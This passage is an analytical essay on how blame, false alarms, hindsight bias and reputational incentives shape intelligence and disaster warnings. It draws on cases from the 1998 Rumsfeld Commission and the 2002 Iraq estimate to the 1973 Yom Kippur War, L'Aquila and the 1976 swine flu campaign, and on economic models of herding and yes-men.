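Critics can also push assessors toward alarm before any disaster happens. In 1995 US intelligence agencies estimated that no new country would be able to hit the mainland United States with a long-range missile for at least fifteen years. Republicans in Congress thought this complacent and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. It concluded in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could have such a missile within about five years of deciding to build one, perhaps with little warning.

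According to Davis's summary, the commission complained that analysts relied too heavily on hard evidence of what a country had already achieved, and assumed that others would develop missiles as the Soviet Union had, through long and visible testing. A hostile state might instead buy or steal the technology. The commission wanted analysts to imagine such routes, look for evidence that would rule them out, and assess the consequences of any they had not yet ruled out. Analysts could then warn earlier than if they waited for proof such as a test flight.

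This is reasonable advice about strategic warning, but it puts the burden of proof on the reassuring view. If analysts must take an alarming possibility seriously until they can exclude it, and the other side hides what it does, they may never be able to drop it. The commission argued that information gaps would matter less as indicators began to match the known facts. But ambiguous facts can fit more than one hypothesis, and an analyst who starts with the alarming one may not notice the others.

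Six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and the criticism seemed justified. In their next major missile estimate, in 1999, the agencies gave much more attention to what countries "could" do, alongside what they were likely to do. This is one of the clearest cases of criticism lowering the standard for a warning, although the launch was also new evidence. It is hard to say whether the lower standard was better. North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017, but a claim that a country could do something is not wrong merely because the country does not do it.

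### After 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September led to a joint inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees and then to the independent 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004. Politicians and journalists accused the agencies of failing to "connect the dots". The CIA had known since early 2000 that two al-Qaeda members, both future hijackers, might have come to the United States, but it did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. A month later FBI agents in Minnesota helped detain Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at one.

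A child's connect-the-dots puzzle shows only the dots that matter, already numbered. The FBI had a great many other leads in 2001, and the Phoenix memo would have looked less striking among them than it does in hindsight. But the failure to add a suspected terrorist's name to the watchlist was an error even without hindsight, because adding it was a routine step that did not depend on foreseeing the plot.

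The members of the 9/11 Commission knew that signals are easier to recognise afterwards, and quoted Wohlstetter on the point. Judging by Fischhoff's students and the mock jurors, knowing this may not have protected them much from hindsight bias. The agencies had also given strategic warning. On 6 August 2001 the president's daily intelligence briefing included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". But the agencies did not know the time, place or method of the attack.

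Threat reporting expanded quickly after the attacks. Officials gave the president a daily "threat matrix", a list of reported plots, many of them not yet verified. An official who left an item off the list might have to explain the omission to an inquiry, whereas including one more carried almost no risk for the official. In March 2002 the government introduced a public colour-coded alert scale. Over the next two years it raised the national level from yellow ("elevated") to orange ("high") five times, and in the nine years the system lasted it never lowered the level to either of the bottom two. Cities and states paid for much of the extra policing during the high alerts.

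This fits the idea that blame lowered the threshold for warning, but it also fits a sincere belief that more attacks were coming. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, writes that the attacks reduced leaders' tolerance for risk and drew their attention to unlikely events with grave consequences. If leaders had come to see a miss as worse than before, an assessor who warned more often was doing what they wanted. The failure to check or filter the reports looks less like honest judgment, because an unverified list gives leaders little idea of which threats to take seriously.

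### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American agencies had thought. According to Moretti, this was partly because analysts expected Iraq to take the fastest route to bomb material, and it had chosen a slower one. When the inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information.

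In September 2002, as the Bush administration argued for action against Iraq, Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment by US intelligence agencies. The agencies often take months to write one, but they finished this one in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted to authorize war. They said with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

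The evidence for these judgments was poor. The nuclear case relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely for rockets, and they were right. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed a revived nuclear programme. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story.

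Garicano and Posner (2005) observe in *Intelligence Failures* that this mistake led to a high-level commission, just as the attacks of 2001 had. The Senate committee and a British inquiry under Lord Butler had already reported in 2004. All three groups examined whether leaders had pressed analysts for the conclusions they wanted, and none found that they had.

These findings are less conclusive than they may seem. Investigators can find out whether anyone gave an improper order, but analysts can guess what their boss wants without being told. The presidential commission itself said that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. Several Democratic senators thought their committee had played down the pressure on analysts.

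Jervis tests this better by looking at what the agencies got right. Both American and British intelligence correctly judged that Saddam Hussein's ties with terrorists were minimal and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after his fall. Neither view helped the case for war. If analysts had simply written what leaders wanted, they would probably have given way on the terrorist links, which the White House was particularly keen to establish. French and German intelligence also suspected that Iraq possessed banned weapons, although their governments opposed the invasion. Pressure is therefore unlikely to have created the belief that Iraq had these weapons, though it may have made analysts express it with more confidence.

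The other explanation is that analysts feared missing a threat again. Butler's inquiry found signs that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced British assessments, and the American commission found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. The Rumsfeld Commission had recommended the same burden of proof for missiles in 1998. By 2002 Rumsfeld was defence secretary again, and Davis was suggesting in a CIA paper that the same standard might apply whenever leaders faced a costly or politically charged defence decision. An analyst who adopted it could have been following professional advice, avoiding blame or trying to please the Pentagon.

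The agencies' judgments about terrorist links also fit this explanation poorly. After 2001 hardly any miss could have brought more blame than failing to notice that Iraq was helping al-Qaeda, yet the agencies did not inflate that threat. Fear of a miss seems to have mattered mostly where analysts already had strong reasons for suspicion, as they did with chemical weapons, which Iraq had owned, used and lied about. Blame is also probably the wrong word for what the agencies remembered from 1991, since few if any analysts had suffered for that underestimate. The agencies had learned that Iraq could hide a weapons programme from them. It was reasonable to give that lesson some weight, but they gave it too much when they treated the lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding.

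Leaders' wishes may better explain what happened after the estimate. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and, with Iraq's eventual cooperation, found no weapons programmes, but neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered. Jervis conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew that war was coming whatever they wrote, and "essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work". That would explain why they didn't correct the estimate, but not the estimate itself, which they had finished in October. Jervis cautions that this explanation is plausible but may not be true.

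He also points out that few people would have cared that analysts were too certain or had left their assumptions unexamined if inspectors had found the weapons. This should limit confidence in all the inquiries, because the same faults may be common in estimates that turned out to be right. If so, finding them in the Iraq files does not prove that they caused the error.

### Whether individuals have much to fear

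Agencies are often blamed for missed attacks, but their staff seldom lose their jobs. Neither the CIA nor the FBI dismissed anyone for failing to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, stayed in office for almost three more years and then received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. In 2005 the CIA's inspector general recommended that the agency consider disciplining several officials, including Tenet, but his successor, Porter Goss, declined.

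If individuals face so little punishment, fear of it may be too weak to explain much, and it might not push them toward alarm anyway. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that people who must answer for results may stick to the consensus, reasoning that "they can't fire all of us". The consensus on Iraq was reassuring before the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 but alarming in 2002, so an analyst who only sought safety in agreement would have understated the threat the first time and overstated it the second.

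This is a good objection to the idea that analysts warn because they expect to be fired. It counts less against other ways blame may influence them. Even mild criticism for misses can slightly lower the threshold for warning if criticism for false alarms is milder still. Analysts who raise a false alarm, but not those who miss an attack, can also use a defence that Tetlock and Mellers call "I made the right mistake": underestimating an enemy is far more dangerous than overestimating one, so it is better to err toward alarm.

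Officials may also blame themselves. Fischhoff observes that someone who wrongly remembers a surprise as foreseeable will feel regret on top of the original harm. For an analyst whose mistake may have contributed to deaths, this regret could be a stronger motive than a reprimand.

The agencies' leaders have more to lose than the analysts, and they write the rules. In 2004 the director of the CIA lost the role of heading the intelligence agencies when Congress created a director of national intelligence. If a chief who fears a similar loss orders staff to pass on every report of a plot, even analysts with no fears for themselves will comply. The agency's output then becomes more alarming even though the analysts' own incentives have hardly changed.

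### L'Aquila

Italy did punish individual assessors, at least for a time. In early 2009 a long series of small tremors worried the residents of L'Aquila, in central Italy. A group of scientists who advised the government on major risks met there on 31 March. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. This reasoning was scientifically unsound. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed about 300 people. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter, sentenced each to six years in prison and ordered them to pay 7.8 million euros.

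Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, present this as punishment for a failure to warn and suggest that the court overestimated the group's foresight. Hindsight may well have influenced the court, but the prosecution's case was mainly about reassurance. Prosecutors argued that officials had persuaded some residents they were safe, and that these residents would otherwise have gone outdoors after the tremors on the final night, as local people traditionally did. Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but an official can know beforehand that there is no good basis for calling a situation favourable.

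In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld the decision a year later. But for the two years before the acquittals, Italian scientists had reason to think that advising the government about a disaster could put them in prison.

Some evidence suggests that officials warned more readily during that time. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, a moderate earthquake struck the Garfagnana area of Tuscany. Several days later the authorities passed on a warning that further shocks were possible, and thousands of people spent a night outside. No large earthquake followed. We would expect this from officials frightened by the verdict, but a single alert is weak evidence. The first shock had temporarily raised the chance of another, and the L'Aquila earthquake had given officials a reason for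 caution even before the trial.

The physicist Luciano Maiani, who chaired the risk commission in 2012, responded to the convictions by resigning the next day, as did some of his colleagues. The prosecution may therefore have affected who was willing to advise the government as well as how readily advisers gave warnings.

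## The cost of false alarms and the push toward silence

After the Garfagnana earthquake, a false alarm led thousands of Italians to spend a night outdoors. Calling up an army or vaccinating a nation is far more expensive, and an official who has once caused such expense for nothing may hesitate to warn again.

### Three costs

The government and the public pay the direct cost of responding to a false alarm, which includes soldiers' wages and lost work. The assessor who gave the warning loses standing, so leaders listen to that person less and may promote somebody else. Warning fatigue may also weaken the response to the next warning, even if it comes from a new assessor with no record of false alarms.

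All three costs raise the warning threshold. With society's losses at 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, the threshold was 1 per cent. If responding costs twice as much, the loss from a false alarm doubles to 2 and the threshold rises to 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

Losing standing after a false alarm can raise the threshold at which it is in an assessor's interest to warn. An assessor who expects 1 unit of blame for a false alarm and 4 for a miss does best to warn once the threat is at least 20 per cent likely. But leaders may be less forgiving the second time. If another false alarm would bring 4 units of blame, as much as a miss, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

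Suppose that leaders now act on every warning but, after a false alarm, will act on only nine in ten until they forget it. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance of another real danger, as serious as the first, before then. The false alarm then adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × 99, or 1.98, to the direct loss of 1. Society's threshold rises to 2.98/101.98, or nearly 3 per cent.

False alarms harm the country when they lead to expensive responses or make leaders stop listening. An assessor who warns less often for those reasons is not distorting the assessment. Concern for one's own standing is more likely to distort a report. But an official's loss of standing can also harm the country, if leaders ignore that official's next warning and it turns out to be right.

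### Israel in 1973

In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian insider who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Only Israel's Military Intelligence analysed such reports, and its chief, Major General Eli Zeira, thought an attack very unlikely, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, prepared for war anyway. In an operation code-named Blue-White, the army called up some reservists and moved units forward, but Egypt did not attack.

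*The Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War of 1973* (Spinder, 2016) puts the cost at 11 million Israeli lira. Other accounts give about 10 million dollars, roughly four times as much. Either sum was small compared with the cost of a war, but people remembered it as money wasted.

Zeira's reputation rose. The Times of Israel column *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) reports that insiders praised him as the one general who had kept his cool, and that Dayan and Elazar did not readily challenge him after that. Zeira had been right that no attack would come, but for the wrong reason. Sadat had intended to attack in May and postponed the war, according to the column, because his Syrian ally needed time to absorb new Soviet weapons. Spinder writes instead that the two countries did not want to embarrass the Soviet Union during its talks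 with the United States. On either account, the May warning could have been sound when Marwan gave it, like the warnings that reached the Dutch in the winter of 1939–40.

Elazar's reputation suffered. Betts (1978) reports in a note to *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers because he had been wrong in May, and he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. Betts's source was a personal communication from Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attacks, four years after the war, which is thin evidence for what Elazar felt. There is better evidence that the May episode strengthened the intelligence officers' side of the argument. On 3 October Aryeh Shalev, the head of research at Military Intelligence, briefed the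 prime minister, Golda Meir. Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 six months earlier. Shalev judged the risk of war low and reminded Meir that his service had been right in May. Brookings reports that she shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down.

There had been many other false alarms. Sadat called 1971 the "Year of Decision" and then did nothing, and he made further threats in 1972. By 1973 Israeli intelligence thought he was crying wolf, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Egypt also held an exercise near the Suez Canal every year. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that it did so partly to get Israel used to seeing troops there. If so, Egypt was deliberately creating warning fatigue through training its army needed anyway.

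Israel received eleven new warnings from foreign intelligence sources in September alone, and on 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly to tell Meir that Syria was ready for war and that Egypt would probably join in. Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk at Military Intelligence, took the king seriously, but Shalev dismissed him as an "alarmist".

Reservists made up four-fifths of Israel's army, and its war plans assumed about two days' notice to assemble them. Elazar's deputy, Israel Tal, urged him to call them up. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Tal argued that if he was wrong they would waste some money and spoil people's holidays, but if Elazar was wrong they would face disaster. His reasoning matches the formula for the warning threshold. On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front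 lines, despite Zeira's assessment, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. He did not recommend a full mobilisation until about five the next morning, after Marwan had told the Mossad that war would start that day. Dayan objected that Marwan's news did not justify a general call-up. It is unclear whether he was thinking of Marwan's April warning, but it can't have made him more willing to mobilise.

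Meir ordered a large call-up later that morning. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, while the reservists were still assembling. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. The war killed 2,656 Israelis. JTA's *Elazar Defends Army’s Conduct of War* reports that Elazar later admitted the war would have looked different if the army had called up the reserves 24 or 48 hours earlier.

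The timing of Elazar's request makes it doubtful that the false alarm in May caused the disaster in October. His lost credibility would be a good explanation if he had pleaded for mobilisation all week and nobody had listened, but he did not ask for it until the last morning. He may have given up arguing, or he may have thought that mobilisation was unnecessary.

*Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995) supports the second possibility. Ben-Zvi draws on the report of the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, and argues that by the morning of 5 October almost all the leaders except Zeira had accepted that war was coming. They were slow to act because they underrated the Arab armies and expected the regular forces to hold out until the reserves arrived. INSS likewise faults Elazar and Dayan for misjudging this risk. The false alarm in May could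 still have had some influence. Leaders who think they can manage without the reserves will be less willing to pay for a second call-up, and more reluctant still if the first one looked foolish. The false alarm probably made delay easier, but there is no good evidence that Israel would have mobilised in time without it.

### Mobilising whenever in doubt

In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, Handel (1977) advised that when an attack is possible it is "always safer to mobilize", even at very high cost, especially for a vulnerable country such as Israel. This looks right given the losses of October 1973, because Israel could have repeated the May alert many times for less than the war cost.

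Handel's rule also carries risks beyond its financial cost. A neighbour may mistake mobilisation for preparation to attack. Spinder writes that Israeli ministers worried about this on 6 October, and Meir asked the Americans to assure Egypt that Israel had no plans to strike. The rule would also work best against an enemy who did not know about it, because one who knew that Israel mobilised at every doubtful sign could keep holding exercises until Israel ran short of money or patience.

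He anticipated some of these problems. He warned armies not to relax during frequent mobilisations and wanted them to develop detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones. Good criteria would raise d-prime. He also thought armies should plan to fight with no warning at all. An army that can survive a surprise loses less from a miss, so it can set a higher threshold and have fewer false alarms.

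### 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after that attack, fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the Israeli border in about thirty places. They killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had held a copy of a Hamas attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall", for over a year, but officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's ability. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training for at least part of the plan, and soldiers watching the border described rehearsals for breaching the fence. Wirtz writes in Military Strategy Magazine that senior officers treated the reports of unusual activity as signs of the terrorism that was common there.

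Earlier false alarms also affected the response on the night before the attack. Hours before it began, Hamas members switched on Israeli SIM cards so that their phones would work inside Israel. An Israeli television channel later reported that about a thousand cards were activated. In February 2024 the army and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, called that figure false in a joint statement, saying that there had been only dozens and that Hamas had activated such cards before. No invasion had followed those earlier activations, so officers had a reason to wait for a clearer sign. The agencies also had an interest in mentioning the earlier activations, because they helped explain why the agencies had not raised the alarm.

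The army's summary of its own inquiry, published in February 2025, put more emphasis on a long-held belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. That is a different failure from warning fatigue, because people can ignore a danger that seems impossible even without a history of false alarms. Israeli officers seem to have disbelieved the Jericho Wall plan from the start. The false alarms probably mattered most in the final hours, when officers had to interpret ambiguous signs quickly.

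The role of Israel's political leaders is more disputed. Security chiefs say they warned the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, during 2023 that Israel's enemies saw its internal divisions as weakness. Netanyahu says that nobody warned him Hamas meant to go to war and that the security chiefs should have woken him the night before the attack. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' political priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore the warnings they receive. If so, fewer false alarms alone would not have made Israel's leaders listen.

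### Evidence on warning fatigue

The effect of fatigue is hard to isolate in cases like these because each has several possible causes. Researchers have studied it more directly through laboratory experiments involving threats and studies of bad-weather warnings.

In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them with another. Their heart rates and skin responses showed less fear the second time. This is good evidence that a cancelled threat makes the next one less frightening, but it does not show that people would fail to protect themselves, because they can take shelter without being very frightened.

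About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for other influences on the death toll. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 per cent higher.

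These are large effects, and deaths are a better measure than what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways their controls missed, such as having storms that are harder to forecast. Simmons and Sutter also found that the harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit from earlier warnings, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more or less readily.

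Later surveys have produced conflicting results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people and found that those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. But people's beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual ratio, so it is unclear how that ratio could have influenced them. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Both studies relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour.

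Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, first Bertha and then Fran. The false alarm over Bertha had little influence on whether people evacuated for Fran. People can watch a hurricane turn away on television, which may help them see that the warning was reasonable.

Professionals may also cope well with false alarms if they can check them for themselves. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 automatic alerts that two aircraft might come too close, of which 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more of the real ones or reacted more slowly. They could see the aircraft on their screens, and had often changed a flight path before the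 alert sounded.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, varied the false-alarm rate in an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and a modest reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved decisions and made participants more willing to follow the advice.

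Fatigue seems to set in when false alarms are very frequent and people have little other information about the danger. It seems weaker, or absent, when they can check the danger themselves or understand why a reasonable warning turned out wrong. This interpretation rests on a handful of quite different studies, none of which tested national leaders. A prime minister can question the assessor, which should help. But strategic warnings are rare and secret, so a leader has few chances to learn how reliable they are, and one expensive false alarm may strongly influence how the leader treats later warnings.

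An assessor who believes in warning fatigue may stay silent even if its actual effect is small. Brookings notes that Israeli intelligence in 1973 was determined not to risk a false alarm at every sign of danger.

### Iraq and the warnings about Ukraine

American and British intelligence warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine about three months before the invasion of 24 February 2022. According to Copple, Germany and France were caught off guard because they refused to believe Vladimir Putin was serious. Many people have blamed this disbelief on the 2002 American estimate that Iraq possessed banned weapons, since both countries had opposed the war that followed.

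There is some evidence that past false alarms make later warnings harder to believe. On 17 February 2022 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council that he knew some people doubted American information about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine because earlier intelligence had not been borne out. He presumably thought people still remembered the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons. That August François Heisbourg, a French security expert, told The Washington Post that the French did not regard American intelligence as naturally reliable and thought it open to political manipulation.

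French officials, however, gave a different reason for their mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the French services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous" cost and thought that Russia had other options. The French could have made that judgment about Russia even if the Iraq error had never happened. Israel made much the same mistake about Egypt in 1973, when its Military Intelligence assumed that an enemy would not start a war it could not win.

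Britain's agencies had made the same mistake about Iraq, yet they were among those giving the warning in 2022. The memory of Iraq was therefore not enough to make a government disbelieve the evidence, although Britain had seen more of the original intelligence than most of Europe had.

Ukraine's government also played down the danger of a Russian invasion, for reasons that had little to do with the intelligence failure over Iraq. Russia had already massed troops near the border in the spring of 2021 and then announced that it was withdrawing them. President Volodymyr Zelensky also said in an interview after the invasion that warning his people earlier would have cost the economy 7 billion dollars a month. The Iraq failure probably gave sceptical Europeans another reason to distrust Washington, but they might well have misjudged the threat without it.

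### Alarmed analysts and reluctant leaders

Zelensky had to choose between accepting a certain loss immediately and risking a much larger one that might never come. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, argues that policymakers tend to gamble in such cases, while the analysts who advise them tend to overestimate the risk. If he is right, policymakers will fail to act on many warnings even if nobody fears blame.

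His case about analysts rests largely on people's tendency to judge probability by how easily examples come to mind. They remember the one coup that happened better than the twenty that could have happened but did not. Imagining an event in detail also makes it seem more likely, and warning analysts imagine wars and massacres as part of their job. Woocher cites research by Tetlock in which experts who worked through several scenarios gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, as the paired answers of Friedman's NATO officials did. People are also too quick to attribute a foreign leader's aggressive act to an aggressive character and overlook the pressures on that leader.

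Unprecedented events may have the opposite effect. If an analyst cannot picture how something would happen, it will seem nearly impossible. Woocher suggests that this contributed to the failures before the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and the attacks of September 2001. Jericho Wall fits this explanation less well, because the Israelis had the scenario in writing and still found it implausible.

Woocher uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, to explain policymakers' decisions. In their 1979 paper, 92 per cent of participants preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. A leader who refuses to pay for prevention may likewise be risking a larger loss to avoid a certain one. Woocher suggests that analysts could present prevention as an investment, or stress that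 it would reduce the risk to almost zero, because people place a high value on near-certainty.

But in the same paper, 83 per cent of respondents chose a certain loss of 5 over a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, as people do when they buy insurance. Threat assessors often warn about dangers that are unlikely but very large, so prospect theory does not clearly predict that leaders will refuse to pay for precautions. They may refuse for simpler reasons, such as a tight budget or an election.

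Woocher calls the picture "far from definitive". Some biases could push in either direction, and he suspects that professional analysts suffer from them less than most people. He also leaves out biases that come from personal motives, so he does not consider blame or careers. Israel in 1973 was the reverse of his pattern, since the intelligence chief was reassuring and the general who had to use the chief's estimates was worried.

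### Swine flu in 1976

President Gerald Ford also behaved differently than Woocher would expect. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of an influenza virus resembling the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the director of the US Centers for Disease Control, wrote in March that there was a "strong possibility" of a widespread outbreak the next winter. He recommended vaccinating nearly everyone in the country, arguing that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. Ford agreed within days, and Congress provided $135 million.

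More than 40 million Americans had the vaccine that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. In December officials suspended the campaign because some people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, so the false alarm injured people as well as wasting money.

Neustadt and Fineberg examined the episode in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the new health secretary, Joseph Califano. They thought Sencer's memorandum had left Ford little choice. If he had rejected it and a pandemic had come, everybody would have learned that he had ignored his experts. They also criticised officials for not estimating the probability of the danger and for deciding whether to produce the vaccine and whether to use it at the same time, rather than separately. The government could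 have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. This would have kept most of the protection against a miss and avoided much of the harm from a false alarm, though a fast epidemic might have spread before enough people could be vaccinated.

In February 1977 Califano removed Sencer, who had held the post for more than ten years. Swine flu was the obvious reason, but it may not have been the only one, since new administrations often replace senior officials. Sencer's reasoning about the two errors was defensible, even if his memorandum overstated how much anyone knew, and it is not clear that a more cautious director would have served the country better. In the 1980s Sencer ran New York City's health department, where critics accused him of responding too slowly to AIDS.

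## How promotion, dismissal and leaders' wishes shape assessments

Sencer lost his post after the epidemic he feared failed to appear. Few assessors have their judgments tested so clearly. Superiors usually decide whom to promote long before anyone knows whether a threat was real, so they look for other signs of competence, such as whether an analyst agrees with respected colleagues or with the superiors themselves. Two economic models show how an analyst judged this way may hide what the evidence suggests.

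### Agreeing with colleagues

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers imitate each other's investments and ignore what they know themselves because a mistake does less harm to a manager's reputation if others made it too. The same reasoning applies to two analysts, Ana and Ben, who judge one after the other whether a neighbouring state will attack.

Suppose the chance of an attack is 50%. Half of all analysts are able and read the evidence correctly three times in four, while the rest do no better than chance. Nobody knows who is able, not even the analysts. Two analysts, Ana and Ben, care only about their reputations, meaning the probability their superiors give to their being able. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding* that the crucial assumption is that able people see a piece of the same truth, whereas the errors of the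 others are random. Two able analysts therefore always read the evidence the same way, even when they are wrong.

Ana speaks first and reports what she sees. If Ben also reports honestly, his superiors will later put the chance that he is able at one of these values:

| | Ben was right | Ben was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed with Ana | 64% | 50% |
| Ben disagreed with Ana | 50% | 17% |

The 17 per cent comes from the three ways Ana could be right and Ben wrong. The probability that only Ben is able and was unlucky is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/32. The other possibilities are that only Ana is able (3/32) or that neither is (2/32). They cannot both be able, because they disagreed. Ben's chance of being able is therefore one in six. If both were wrong, they might both be able and have been misled together, which raises Ben's chance to three in six.

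Now suppose that Ana predicts peace and Ben's evidence points to an attack. The two readings cancel out, so Ben still thinks an attack is as likely as not. An honest report would leave his reputation at 50 or 17 per cent, an average of 33. Copying Ana would leave it at 64 or 50, an average of 57, so he copies her. Superiors who realise this will stop giving him credit for agreeing, but his reputation will then stay at its starting level of 50 per cent, which is still better than the average of 33 from reporting honestly.

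A leader who hears Ana and Ben agree learns only what Ana knew. Ben would also have copied her if she had predicted an attack, so the model does not imply a bias towards reassurance over alarm.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that analysts may herd even if able people do not err together. In that case, Ben's reputation would be 60 per cent if he was right and 33 per cent if he was wrong, whatever Ana had said. If war and peace were equally likely at the outset, he would have no reason to copy her. But if the initial chance of an attack was 40 per cent, Ben would still think peace more likely after Ana's reading and his own cancelled out. Predicting peace would then give him an expected reputation of 49 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for predicting war.

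In this version Ben's report is his honest best guess, but it conceals that his evidence pointed to war. A leader who would want a warning at a 1 per cent chance of attack needs to know that. Real analysts can do better than Ben by stating a probability or writing a dissent, and most of them care about more than their reputations. The model shows how the incentive works but not how strong it is.

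### Agreeing with the boss

In Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the pressure to conform comes from a supervisor trying to make a subordinate work hard. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants an estimate of something nobody will be able to check. The boss also has a rough estimate, and can judge the subordinate's work only by how close the two estimates are. This test is reasonable because careful work should bring the subordinate's estimate closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to the boss's. It fails once the subordinate has some idea of what the boss thinks.

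Suppose an analyst's research suggests that an enemy has 400 tanks, but the analyst has heard office gossip that the boss believes there are 200. The analyst is rewarded for matching the boss, and so reports a best guess of the boss's figure. The analyst bases that guess on both the gossip, which may be wrong, and the research, which is some evidence of what the boss has seen. If the analyst gives the gossip three times as much weight as the research, the report will be (3 × 200 + 400)/4, or 250 tanks. A boss who believes there are 200 will take this as independent support, though the research pointed to 400. To recover the original figure, the boss would have to know what gossip the analyst had heard and how much weight the analyst gave it.

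Nobody in this example has threatened the analyst or asked for a particular answer. Prendergast concludes that an employer may do better to give up performance incentives and accept less effort in return for honesty. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, describe the analyst's motive slightly differently, saying that a subordinate who contradicts the boss risks appearing not to understand the problem.

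Overcoming Bias reasonably objects that a boss in this position should hide any opinion until the report is in, because an analyst who knows the boss's figure can copy it. But real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their views obvious. They may want to show who is in charge, or they may answer to superiors who judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Political leaders also have to defend their policies in public, so a president who explains a war on television cannot hide his view of it from his analysts.

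### Intelligence agencies and Wall Street

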